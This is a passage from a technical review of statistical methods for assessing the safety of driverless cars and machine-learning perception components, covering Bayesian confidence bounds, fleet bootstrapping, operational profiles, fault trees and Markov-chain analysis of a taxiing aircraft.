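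Both effects arise because φ is an average over every level of safety the old car might have. Suppose a company replaces a safety monitor with one built by stricter methods, and such replacements have been better in 90% of past comparisons. If the old monitor turns out to be exceptionally good, the replacement may well be worse, and the 90% figure no longer applies. Suppose instead the company keeps the old monitor and adds a second, independent one that can also stop the car. If an extra stop never causes a crash, the new system fails only where the old one would also have failed, however good the old one was. The remaining doubt is whether there are mistakes in the design or the analysis.

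Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call the second situation unconditional improvement, meaning that φ applies whatever the old failure probability is. The sceptic can then no longer assume that the new car is worse only when the old one was very reliable. As failure-free experience with the old version grows, the worst-case confidence in the new one approaches the value given by the single-setting formula with φ in place of θ. Without any new testing, that value is φ, so an assessor who is 97% sure of the improvement can eventually claim at most 97% confidence in the new system. In the driverless-car example with φ at 0.9, the ceiling rises only from 88% to 90%. The larger benefit is that further success in the old setting no longer weakens the claim.

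The theorem covers only the limit in which the old version's record is very long, so it does not give the confidence after 50 or 100 million miles. It also does not fit every change. A retrained network may lose abilities its predecessor had, and Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that developers also change cars to improve performance, which need not make them safer.

### From winter to summer

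When the season changes, the car and the roads stay the same, and only how often each condition occurs changes. In the 2026 paper, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a car that has operated in a city through autumn and winter and will next operate there in spring and summer. They count scenarios, which are short sequences of traffic events, instead of miles. In their example, 14% of winter scenarios are adverse, compared with 9% in summer, and they use this difference to motivate a φ of 0.9. For both seasons, they set the goal at one failure in 10,000 scenarios, the claim at one in 1,000 and θ at 0.8.

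They report that adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios to 200 failure-free summer ones raises the worst-case confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%. They estimate that the winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and find that the benefit levels off as the number of winter scenarios grows.

These figures need checking, because the short paper omits the proof and its stated constraints allow a less favourable prior. For example, an assessor could give 10% probability to each of three kinds of car: one that never fails in winter but is just worse than the claim in summer, one that is just worse than the claim in both seasons, and one that always fails in winter but meets its goal in summer. The remaining 70% goes to a car that meets its goal exactly in both seasons. This prior satisfies every constraint but gives confidences of only 82.7% and 84.7%, so the true worst-case values can be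 no higher. Under the same prior, confidence starts to fall again after about 2,200 winter scenarios.

The choice of φ is also open to question. Fewer adverse scenarios make summer safer only if the car's failures are concentrated in those scenarios. A car that copes well with rain but misjudges cyclists could fail more often in summer if more people cycle then. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave it to future work to derive φ from measured differences between the seasons.

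### Expanding a fleet in stages

Companies can also limit what they claim at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of the Airbus A320 family, which had made over 62 million flights, whereas the tests before certification might amount to about a thousand flights. Those tests cannot support a claim about the lifetime of an aircraft type, but together with other assurance they may support a claim about a small fleet's first six months. If those months pass without a failure, they support a claim about the next six months with a larger fleet.

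Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, turn this practice into a calculation, which they call confidence bootstrapping. They ask for the probability that a stated amount of future operation will pass without a mishap. The assessor supplies only P, the probability that the system has no design fault that could cause one. If T past demands have passed safely, the probability that the next kT will also pass safely is at least the lowest value of

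[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T + kT)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T],

where q is the failure probability of a faulty system and the sceptic may choose it freely. A high q is a poor choice for the sceptic because the system would probably have failed already. A very low q is poor too, since the system would probably survive the next stage. The worst value lies in between. With P at 82%, for example, the worst faulty system would have had a 48% chance of surviving the record so far, and the confidence in an equally long future is 95%, compared with 50% for an assessor with no prior view.

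The result depends on the ratio k, not on the length of the record. Bishop and colleagues use the term confidence horizon for the amount of future operation that the record supports at the required confidence. For 95% confidence, a horizon five times as long as the past record requires a P of 92%. A horizon a hundred times as long requires a P of almost 95%, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior.

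If a fleet stays the same size and k is 5, two months of safe operation support the next ten. A growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so the horizon in calendar time is √(k + 1) − 1 times the period already completed. With the same k, a year of safe operation then supports about 17 more months, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size.

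Managers can use the calculation to decide how quickly to expand. In one example, five vehicles for a restricted site, such as a mine, run for two years without a mishap. If the fleet stayed at five, that record would support a horizon of another ten years. If the factory then delivers ten vehicles a month, the horizon falls to ten months. If it instead delivers three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months.

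Bishop and colleagues also give the example of a small test fleet of driverless cars on public roads. An assessor is 80% confident that the accident rate is at most one in 100 million kilometres and requires a 90% chance of no mishap, which gives a k of 3. One car drives in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. These 13 vehicle-months then support another 39, or 4.3 months for the nine cars. Bishop and colleagues treat the low accident rate as zero, an approximation they accept for the first 100 vehicle-months at 10,000 kilometres a month.

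The scheme limits the risk at each stage after the first. The first month has no earlier record to build on, so the worst-case chance of a mishap is the full 20% prior doubt. A safety driver or a closed test track would have to reduce that risk. Each later stage still allows up to a 10% chance of a mishap, and other road users bear much of that risk, although the total over all stages cannot exceed the initial 20%.

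The calculation assumes that someone can justify P, that demands are independent, and that the system and its use do not change. Bishop and colleagues expect these conditions to hold often for vehicles with simple tasks in protected places, and much less often for cars sold to the public. A software update changes the system, so the assessor then needs a φ to apply the old version's record to the new one. A mishap caused by the design is more serious because it proves that the system had a fault, which reduces P to zero. The company would have to build a new argument before it could continue.

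### Extrapolating the trend in disengagements

Reliability growth models extrapolate from past failures and repairs, so frequent changes are part of their data. The models differ in how much each fault is assumed to contribute to the failure rate, and each gives a probability distribution for the distance to the next failure.

For their 2019 trial on Waymo's road tests, Zhao and colleagues had only monthly totals of disengagements and miles, but the models need the number of miles between one disengagement and the next. They therefore placed the disengagements at random within each month, and repeated this to see whether the results depended on the placement.

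The researchers compared each model's forecasts with the gaps between failures that followed, because the apparent plausibility of a model's assumptions has been a poor guide in the past. If a model is well calibrated, 30% of the observed gaps should fall within the shortest 30% of its predicted distribution, and likewise for every other percentage. If half of them fall there, the model has been too optimistic, predicting gaps that are too long. Recalibration applies this correction to the next forecast, so a predicted 30% chance of failure by a given time becomes 50%.

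Before recalibration, the Goel–Okumoto model was somewhat optimistic and the Littlewood–Verrall model somewhat pessimistic. The Musa–Okumoto model was the best calibrated, and recalibration made it slightly more pessimistic. A well-calibrated forecast can still be vague, so the researchers also compared the probability density that each model had assigned to the observed gaps. After the 400th disengagement, four recalibrated models gave similar forecasts and were about equally accurate. All four were more accurate than the recalibrated Goel–Okumoto model, which was still too optimistic. The median forecast of 7,000 to 8,000 miles came from these four.

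Such a forecast helps a company plan its road tests. Zhao and colleagues reject it as a basis for safety claims, even where past forecasts have been accurate. Human drivers in 2013 averaged about 92 million miles per death, some 12,000 times the forecast distance, and there is no established way to convert one figure into the other. Some disengagements happen because the driver is nervous or the ride is uncomfortable. At other times, Zhao and colleagues point out in the 2020 study, neither the driver nor the car notices a dangerous situation, and only luck prevents a crash.

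Better software may also make the driver less attentive. Suppose a car gets into 100 dangerous situations over some distance and its driver intervenes in 90 of them. After an update, it gets into only 50 over the same distance, but the driver has come to trust it and intervenes in 30. Disengagements have fallen by two-thirds, while the dangerous situations that nobody caught have doubled from 10 to 20. If regulators rewarded fewer disengagements, companies would have a reason to discourage drivers from intervening.

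Cleaner logs could reduce these problems, but would not show that the latest update followed the trend. Zhao and colleagues suggest that extrapolation might become acceptable if developers could show that every update makes hazardous failures rarer, but they describe such an argument as "yet to be invented, perhaps infeasible". Restricting how the network learns might help, as might extensive simulation and regression tests before each release. A company with such evidence could also use it to support φ for a single update, without relying on the trend.

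## Modelling the inputs the system will meet

Engineers can account for varying conditions of use by measuring the failure rate under each condition and weighting the rates by the operational profile.

### Weighting failure rates by use

Suppose a pedestrian detector fails once in 10,000 uses by day and once in 100 on wet nights. If 90% of its use is by day and 10% on wet nights, its overall failure probability is

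0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109.

Wet nights contribute 92% of this figure. If they make up 20% of use instead of 10%, the failure probability is 0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.00208. An error of ten percentage points in the profile therefore nearly doubles the failure probability, whereas an error that doubled the daytime failure rate would add only 8%.

A tester who ignores the profile can easily pass this detector even though it fails more often than claimed. The test for a claim of one failure in 1,000 uses has 2,995 trials. If all of them take place by day, the detector has a 74% chance of passing. If one in ten takes place on a wet night, the chance falls to 3.8%.

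Measuring each condition separately also lets the tester run more tests on wet nights, where most of the failures are, and correct for this through the weights. If the profile later changes, the tester can recalculate the total without repeating the tests. However, each condition needs enough tests, and someone has to justify the estimate of how often it occurs.

This arithmetic helps to assess φ, the probability that a system is no worse in a new setting than in the old one. For a change of season, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest comparing the two profiles using weather statistics, traffic measurements, records of route use and expert judgements of difficulty. Suppose a car's failure probability is a in adverse scenarios and b in all others, and only the mix changes, from 14% adverse in winter to 9% in summer. Its overall failure probability falls by 0.05 × (a − b), so summer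 is no worse as long as a is at least b. φ is therefore the probability that the car fails at least as often in adverse scenarios as in others. We can establish whether it does from separate failure records for the two kinds of scenario, but not from weather statistics.

Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, argues that any method that uses a single failure rate per mile, including conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), can be too optimistic. He instead gives each operating condition its own uncertain failure rate. He also treats the share of driving in each condition as uncertain, using a Dirichlet prior, which is standard for shares that add up to one. In examples he constructed, an accident-free record can leave the assessor more pessimistic than before the driving began.

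Driving without a failure can raise the estimated failure rate, as an invented example shows. An assessor expects 10% of drives to take place on wet nights, but gives this estimate only the weight of ten observed drives. The assessor estimates failure rates of one in 10,000 drives by day and one in 100 on wet nights, giving each the weight of a single failure observed in that many drives. The car then completes 100 drives without a failure, 30 of them on wet nights. The expected share of wet nights rises to 28%, while the 30 successes lower the estimated wet-night failure rate only from 0.01 to 0.0077. The overall estimate therefore roughly doubles, from 0.00109 to 0.00224. An assessor who started from the same average but pooled all the drives would have lowered it to 0.00098.

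The pooled calculation is sound if the test miles have the same mix of conditions as future use. Popov calls this a strong assumption that is hard to justify and even harder to enforce. His examples prove that pooling can mislead but do not show how often it does in practice. His own model assumes that the failure rates in different conditions are independent, so experience on wet nights gives no information about the failure rate on dry ones.

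### Dividing the input space into cells

"Wet night" is a broad category, and a detector may handle one image from a wet night well and another badly. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divide the inputs much more finely. They split the whole space of possible inputs into small cells and treat each cell as a condition of its own. The failure probability per classification, λ, is then

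λ = Σ Op_i λ_i,

where Op_i is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λ_i is the probability that the classifier gets an input in that cell wrong.

The demonstration uses a problem posed by the railway company Siemens Mobility. Each input is a point in a square, given by two numbers between 0 and 1, and the classifier assigns it one of two labels. The points might stand for red and green traffic lights.

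Each cell must be small enough that all the inputs in it have the same correct label. To choose the size, Dong and colleagues rely on the observation that, in real image collections, a minimum distance separates images with different true labels. From the distances between differently labelled points in their data, they estimate that cells should be less than 0.004013 wide. They choose 0.004, which gives a 250 by 250 grid of 62,500 cells.

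They then use kernel density estimation to estimate how often inputs will fall in each cell. This method places a smooth hump on every recorded input and averages the humps into a continuous density. The density at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's area of 0.000016, gives Op_i. Repeating the calculation on randomly resampled versions of the data shows how uncertain the estimate is.

Estimating a cell's misclassification rate λ_i requires a correct label for the cell. If the labelled data in the cell all share one label, the analysts use it. If the labels differ, the cell straddles a boundary between classes, and the analysts cautiously set λ_i to 1. Empty cells cause most of the difficulties. For these, the analysts run the classifier on random points in the cell and adopt its most frequent label. Once a cell has a label, they sample slightly different inputs throughout it and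 calculate the fraction that the classifier labels differently.

This last step turns robustness, the stability of a classifier's answers under small changes to the input, into evidence of reliability, but only if the label is correct. Dong and colleagues point out that a classifier that answers "dog" to every image is perfectly robust but unreliable.

Finally, the analysts multiply the two estimates for each cell and add up the products. Writing E for an expected value and V for a variance, each cell contributes

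E[λ_i]² V[Op_i] + E[Op_i]² V[λ_i] + V[λ_i] V[Op_i]

to the variance of the total. Adding 1.96 times the square root of the total variance to the estimate gives an upper bound with 97.5% confidence.

The method needs seven assumptions:

1. A minimum distance separates inputs with different true labels, and the existing data are sufficient to estimate it.
2. The data follow the operational profile.
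3. All inputs in a cell smaller than the minimum distance have the same true label.
4. The classifier does better than random guessing in every cell.
5. All inputs within a cell are equally likely.
6. The unknown probabilities of use and misclassification rates of all the cells are independent of one another.
7. When there are too many cells to examine and the analysts sample some of them, the sampling is the main source of uncertainty, so they can ignore errors in the individual estimates.

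The sixth assumption, that cells are independent, cannot be exactly true. The probabilities of use must add to one, and neighbouring cells draw on the same recorded inputs, so their estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction. If the contributions of 100 neighbouring cells have equal variances and are perfectly correlated, the variance of their sum is 100 times what the formula gives. Dong and colleagues concede that independence is hard to justify and say they assumed it largely to keep the mathematics manageable.

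### An estimate below the test error

For the 62,500 cells, the method gives a failure probability of 0.0049. On separate test data, the same classifier had an error rate of 0.018, nearly four times as high. The classifier's robustness, which Dong and colleagues give as the reason for the low estimate, cannot account for the gap. If the test points follow the operational profile, the test error also estimates λ directly, so the two figures should agree apart from chance.

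The labelling of empty cells is a more likely cause. Suppose the true boundary between the classes is a vertical line, and the classifier has placed it 0.02 too far to the right. If the inputs are evenly spread, it misclassifies 2% of them, all in a strip five cells wide. In an empty cell inside this strip, the classifier gives every random point the same wrong label, so the vote assigns that label to the cell and the estimated error there is zero. The points' labels disagree only in the column of cells that the classifier's boundary crosses, which adds at most 0.002 to the total estimated error. If all the cells in the strip are empty, the method therefore misses at least nine-tenths of the error.

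The fourth assumption rules out such a strip, because the classifier does worse than guessing there. But a slightly misplaced boundary is an ordinary mistake for a classifier. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong if the classifier performs very badly in some regions, and suggest paying people to label more inputs, which would bring back some of the cost the method was meant to avoid.

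Other causes may have contributed. The humps in the density estimate are 0.2 wide, fifty times the width of a cell. Smoothing on this scale moves probability out of crowded areas, and the boundary, where most errors occur, runs through a crowded area. Some probability also spills over the edges of the square. With evenly spread data, nearly 30% of the total would be lost unless the analysts rescaled the weights. If the labelled cells contained training data, their error rates would be unusually low, since the classifier got only 0.05% of its training points wrong. A small test set could also have given an unlucky result.

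In two further artificial data sets, one estimate was 0.0083 against a test error of 0.080, and the other was 0.0052 against 0.0079. The estimates were furthest from the test errors where the data were sparsest.

The upper bounds do not cover these gaps. For the first example, Dong and colleagues report a bound of 0.004899, barely above the estimate. Adding 1.96 times the variance to the estimate, instead of 1.96 times the standard deviation, gives the same figure. Their own formula gives about 0.0088, still only half the test error. For the two further data sets, the formula gives about 0.016, a fifth of the test error, and about 0.008, roughly equal to the test error.

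### From a square to photographs

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in each input, so nobody could examine every cell for an image. Dong and colleagues instead use a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a few numbers and can rebuild an approximate image from them. They estimate the operational profile in the compressed space, where the data are less thinly spread. They then rebuild an image from each compressed point and surround it with a "ball" of slightly altered images. A sampling method designed for rare failures estimates the error rate λ_i in each of k randomly chosen balls, and the overall estimate is the weighted average

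λ ≈ Σ w_i λ_i / Σ w_i,

where w_i is the ball's probability of use.

They applied this to two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). For each, they compared a normally trained classifier with one that had undergone adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network.

| Collection | Training | Test error | Estimated failure probability |
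|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Normal | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 16.28% | 9.7% |

For the digits, the estimates are about 50 and 120 times lower than the test errors. Part of the reason may be that 60,000 of the 70,000 images in the collection are training images, so most of the balls may surround images the classifier had already learned from. The weights were also very uneven, so a few heavily weighted balls can dominate the result.

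For the photographs, normal training is almost twice as good by test error, but adversarial training is three times as good by the estimate. Which classifier is better depends on the images it will meet. The balls allow every colour value to change by up to a tenth of its range, and under the fifth assumption all such changes are equally likely. The estimate is informative if a camera produces this much noise, but test error is the better guide if images in use are as clean as the test set. Dong and colleagues suggest that analysts should ideally model natural variations, such as changes in lighting, but this requires evidence about how those variations are distributed.

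The main case study is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and other equipment. It has to recognise six kinds of object, including an oil barrel and its own docking cage, and a mistake could lead it to collide with what it is inspecting. Each camera image consists of 196,608 numbers, which the autoencoder compresses to eight. The rebuilt images preserve the essential features of the objects but blur the background. If cloudy water or clutter causes the detector to fail, the eight numbers may contain little information about those conditions, in which case the profile cannot weight them properly. The images also came from a simulator, so differences between simulated and real images add further uncertainty.

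Adversarial training reduced the vehicle's estimated failure probability but also lowered ordinary performance somewhat. Mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that reflects both missed objects and false detections, fell from 0.917 to 0.854 on test images, and from 0.911 to 0.715 for the docking cage.

Adversarial training reduced accuracy more for a real wheeled robot that had to recognise five traffic signs. Its mean average precision fell from 0.988 to 0.814 on training images, and to 0.801 on test images. For the one-way sign, the test score fell from 0.990 to 0.520. A developer who reported only the robustness gain would have missed these losses. Dong and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can harm reliability if it sacrifices too much accuracy for robustness.

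The method's results agreed with those from simple random sampling on CORONET, a hospital tool that predicts how severely COVID-19 will affect cancer patients. The tool uses only 11 inputs, and the researchers could draw 100,000 random samples. This agreement supports the sampling calculation, but the comparison would reveal mistakes in the labels only if the random samples had correct labels from another source.

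Even a perfect estimate would cover only part of what a detector does. Dong and colleagues count only the frame in which an object first appears, to keep the inputs roughly independent. They leave the object's location, detection timing and tracking to later work. They also intend their estimates to supply the prior evidence that CBI needs. An assessor who used estimates from the artificial examples for this purpose would set the prior confidence in a low failure rate too high.

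### A separate estimate for each driving situation

Engineers can avoid the problem of labelling cells by dividing inputs into situations that people recognise and collecting real, labelled examples of each. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) does this with data from ordinary driving. Its method can use a component in shadow mode, where the car records the component's outputs without acting on them.

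Analysts list features of the surroundings, such as weather and time of day, and every combination of values becomes a situation. For each one, they keep a count of successes, r, and failures, s. Subjective logic, a way of reasoning about probabilities that keeps lack of evidence separate from evidence of failure, turns these counts into three numbers. Belief in success is r/(r + s + 2), disbelief is s/(r + s + 2), and uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2). Without other information, half of the uncertainty counts towards success, which gives an expected success rate of

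(r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

A uniform prior would give the same result. The choice of prior matters little for a detector that often fails, but it would matter a great deal for a claim of one failure in a million.

Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 uses in eight situations with known failure rates, and the estimates approached the true values. They then tested a current object detector on images from BDD100K, a public collection of driving photographs. They measured recall, which here is the fraction of the people pictured that the detector found.

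| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

Recall in fog at dawn or dusk looks far worse than average, although the figure comes from only 22 people. If the true recall were 65% and the detections were independent, fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples of this size would have so few detections. But several of those people may appear in the same photograph, so one bad photograph could account for many of the misses.

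Fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the data are in fog, so fog hardly affects the average. Even if that share rose to 5%, overall recall would fall only from 65.3% to 63.3%. A detector could therefore meet a target for average recall while missing three out of four people in fog. If engineers estimate recall separately for each situation, they can see where to collect more data, or where to forbid the car to drive until they have.

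CUBICS can also combine the situations into one weighted figure. For people, the expected recall is the same as with pooling, because the weights come from the same photographs. The stated uncertainty is 21 times larger because it includes uncertainty about the situations with little data and about how often each situation occurs. It is still small, at 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A car may be unable to identify its situation with certainty. If it assigns an 80% probability to one situation and 20% to another, CUBICS adds 0.8 of an observed failure to the first and 0.2 to the second. This ignores the fact that the failure is itself evidence about the situation. Suppose the car assigns an 80% probability to daytime conditions, where it fails once in 10,000 uses, and 20% to wet-night conditions, where it fails once in 100. If it then fails, Bayes' theorem gives a 96% probability that it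 was in wet-night conditions. Splitting the failure 80 to 20 would make wet-night conditions look safer than they are.

Mislabelled data have a similar effect. If a weather classifier wrongly files 1% of the clear-day detections under fog at dawn or dusk, the expected recall there rises from 25% to about 51%, and the stated uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030 because there appear to be more observations. This calculation suggests that mislabelling can both erode the benefit of separate estimates and produce false precision. Herd and colleagues found that small amounts of mislabelling visibly change the estimates for sparse situations, but concluded that this mainly erodes the benefit of separate estimates and does not produce false precision.

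Describing the situations in more detail soon leaves too little data for each one. Twenty yes-or-no features produce more than a million combinations, whereas the test photographs contained fewer than 25,000 people. Herd and colleagues propose grouping related situations or modelling the features separately, which would require further assumptions about how the situations resemble one another. Even within a situation, failing to detect a pedestrian just ahead is more dangerous than missing a distant one behind a parked car, but both count as one failure.

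### When the conditions of use change

The data may misrepresent operating conditions from the start. Dong and colleagues note that developers usually collect balanced training data so that the system performs well on every class of input. In the pedestrian detector example, equal numbers of daytime and wet-night images would give a failure probability of 0.00505, nearly five times the true figure. Analysts can correct this by reweighting the data if they know how often each condition occurs. Otherwise, they can build a more realistic data set from records of similar products, expert knowledge and simulated inputs.

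A profile is easier to keep up to date than a failure rate because nobody has to label the new inputs. Dong and colleagues suggest updating the density estimate continuously while the system operates and adding a detector for sudden changes. These measures would detect a shift towards night driving, but not an increase in errors within a cell, such as one caused by a scratched camera lens, unless the scratches also made the images look unusual.

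The record of failures needs updating too, but CUBICS weights old and new observations equally. Suppose a detector finds 90% of people in its first 10,000 cases, and its recall then drops to 60%. After another 1,000 cases, the estimate is still 87%. Herd and colleagues list this among the method's limitations and propose gradually discounting old data. That would make the estimate respond faster but leave less evidence for each situation.

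Profiles also differ between vehicles of the same type. A second paper by Popov, *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (2025), proposes that each car estimate its profile from its own driving but take the failure rate in each condition from the whole fleet, which accumulates evidence about rare conditions much faster than any one car could. Suppose the pedestrian detector must fail at most once in 500 uses, a probability of 0.002. A fleet that spends 10% of its time on wet nights meets this requirement, with a failure probability of 0.00109, but a car that spends 20% of its time on wet nights does not, at 0.00208. The manufacturer could warn that car's owner without recalling every vehicle.

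Popov tested the idea only on constructed examples. He looked for suitable field data, but the American, British and German accident databases he examined did not seem to contain enough detail. A fleet operator would have to record how far its cars drove in each condition as well as where they crashed.

He also questions whether an average is the right target. A manufacturer could meet it by improving the car in common conditions while putting less effort into dangerous but rare ones. Regulators could instead require the car to meet the target in every condition for which they approve it. The example detector would then miss the target on wet nights, however rare they were. Making the same claim separately for eight situations also takes eight times as many failure-free trials.

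A system can also use its current conditions to decide whether to continue. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, describe this for self-parking cars. They start with hazards, such as hitting a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and trace the conditions that could contribute to them, including rain, fog, lighting and speed. A Bayesian network, which represents how the probabilities of different events depend on one another, then combines current measurements with evidence about the detector and its training data. The network estimates how likely the detector is to behave correctly at that moment and how uncertain that estimate is.

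The limits of safe operation come partly from simulation. A decision tree, a program that learns a series of yes-or-no rules from examples, finds the combinations of conditions in which the simulated car stayed safe. Some of the rules look odd. Under one, when the sun is low and visibility is below about 4.8 kilometres, the car is within its limits with vehicle lighting of up to 60 lux but outside them with brighter lighting. The rule may reflect a real effect, such as glare, or a quirk of the simulator or of a small sample. Engineers would need to find out which before using the rule to decide when a car may drive.

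None of these methods gives any weight to a condition that nobody has listed and that does not appear in the data. If the pedestrian detector meets such a condition in one use in 1,000, and always fails there, its failure probability rises from 0.00109 to about 0.0021. Doubling the share of wet nights would have as large an effect, but changing the weights would not reveal the missing condition.

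## Calculating system failure from component errors

A detector that misses a pedestrian in one camera frame may find them in the next, a fraction of a second later, and the car can still brake in time. The car's failure probability therefore differs from the detector's error rate. To calculate the failure probability from the error rate, engineers need a model of the architecture, which describes how the parts are connected and which combinations of errors are dangerous. Component errors are common enough to count, so engineers can use them in the model to calculate a system failure probability that is too small to measure directly.

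### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with the event engineers want to avoid and works back to the component failures that could cause it. An OR gate joins events that can each cause the event above it on their own, and an AND gate joins events that must all occur to cause it. If the events are rare and independent, analysts add their probabilities at an OR gate and multiply them at an AND gate.

Suppose a car hits a pedestrian if its camera system and its radar both miss him, or if the brakes fail. Per encounter, the camera system misses one pedestrian in 1,000, the radar misses one in 100, and the brakes fail once in 10 million. The failure probability is then

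0.001 × 0.01 + 0.0000001 = 0.0000101,

or about one in 100,000. Testing that claim directly, at 95% confidence, would take about 300,000 encounters without a failure. Testing the camera and radar separately takes 2,995 and 299, although the two bounds then hold together with only 90% confidence. The saving comes entirely from the multiplication at the AND gate, and so from the assumption that camera and radar fail independently.

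Fault trees suit parts that either work or have failed, such as pumps and valves. A perception network makes small errors continually, and their effect depends on where the vehicle is and what it has just done. If the network estimates that an aircraft is pointing slightly left when it is pointing straight ahead, the error is harmless in the middle of a taxiway but dangerous at the edge.

### Replacing the network with its error rates

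The network's output determines how the vehicle moves, and the movement determines what the camera records next. Engineers can usually describe the controller and the vehicle's motion with equations, but they have no equation for every image the camera might produce. Analysts therefore represent the camera and network with a single confusion matrix, a table of how often the network gives each possible answer for each true state of the world.

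The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. A probabilistic model checker, such as PRISM or Storm, then calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a given number of steps. It uses the transition probabilities directly instead of sampling simulated runs, so very small probabilities are no harder to calculate than large ones.

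*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) gives an algorithm for building the chain. For each state of the car and each label the classifier might report, the algorithm looks up the controller's response and adds that label's probability to the corresponding transition.

In their example, a car must stop just before a pavement where a pedestrian is standing. The classifier recognises the pedestrian with probability 10/15, reports some other object with probability 2/15 and reports an empty pavement with probability 3/15. These are invented figures. The car starts at its top speed of 10 cells per step and can change speed by only one cell per step. Reports of a pedestrian or an object make it slow down, and a report of an empty pavement makes it speed up. To stop in the right place,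 it must avoid the "empty" report nine times running and then recognise the pedestrian on the tenth step. The probability is

(12/15)^9 × 10/15 = 0.0895.

(The paper prints 0.895, ten times the correct value.) A car whose classifier is right two-thirds of the time therefore stops correctly 9% of the time.

The example also shows why developers cannot judge a classifier by one score. Raising recall usually lowers precision, the share of its pedestrian reports that are correct. The car stops more reliably for pedestrians but also more often when none are present. Badithela and colleagues conclude that maximising either score alone cannot satisfy all the requirements.

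Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2022) use such models to design the controller as well as assess it. Their method, DeepDECS, runs verification checks on the network's answers and then searches for a controller that meets the safety requirements given the remaining uncertainty. For example, a robot might act on an answer that passed the checks and wait after one that did not. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) addresses the same problem for controllers that a robot generates while operating.

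### An aircraft on a taxiway

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applied the approach to TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading angle. The researchers sorted these estimates into five positions and three headings, and compared them with the true values for 11,108 images supplied by Boeing. The table gives the results for the heading.

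| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The aircraft fails if it strays more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. It starts on the line, pointing straight ahead. The paper plots the failure probabilities without stating their values, but they can be calculated from its published code. The aircraft has a 2.6% chance of exceeding one of these limits within three moves. Within 29 moves, it has about a 21% chance of leaving the taxiway and a 25% chance of turning too far.

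These figures describe a very coarse model of an experimental system, in which one wrong turn can exceed the angle limit. They are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting accidents. For instance, Păsăreanu and colleagues added a guard that checks values inside the network for patterns that had accompanied large errors on a separate set of images. The guard rejected 18% of the images. On the rest, TaxiNet's accuracy rose from 70% to 76% for heading and from 62% to 66% for position. These modest gains reduce the chance of breaking a limit within three moves from 2.6% to 1.2%.

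The system takes another picture after each rejection and aborts after ten rejections in a row. The model gives each picture an independent 17.9% chance of rejection, so the probability of ten in a row is 0.179^10, or about three in 100 million. But if the guard rejects a picture because the sun is shining into the lens, it will probably reject one taken a moment later too. If sunlight caused ten rejections in a row on one approach in 1,000, the chance of aborting would be about one in 1,000.

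### When errors persist from frame to frame

A calculation that assumes independent errors can greatly underestimate the probability of system failure. Suppose a driverless car's detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames, and a collision follows only if it misses the same pedestrian in five consecutive frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of five in a row is 0.05^5, or 3.1 × 10^−7. But suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 wears clothing that the detector misses in every frame, and it misses everyone else in 4.9% of frames. The average miss rate is still 5%, but the probability of five misses in a row is now 1 × 10^−3, about 3,200 times as high.

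A confusion matrix is the same in both cases because it counts frames without recording which of them belong together. An engineer who looked for dependence between neighbouring frames might also find little to worry about, because the probability of a miss rises only from 5% to 6.8% after a miss in the previous frame. A Markov chain that uses this 6.8% gives a probability of 1.1 × 10^−6 for five misses in a row, which is still about 900 times too low. The chain applies a slightly higher miss rate after any miss, but the danger comes from a few pedestrians whom the detector misses every time.

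Persistent errors can be less harmful than independent ones. In Badithela and colleagues' example, the car needs ten suitable reports in a row, so a single error can cause a failure. If the classifier instead settled on one label and repeated it, the car would stop correctly with probability 10/15, or 67%, compared with 9% for independent errors. The usual calculation is therefore too optimistic only for systems that are designed to tolerate isolated errors and fail after a run of them.

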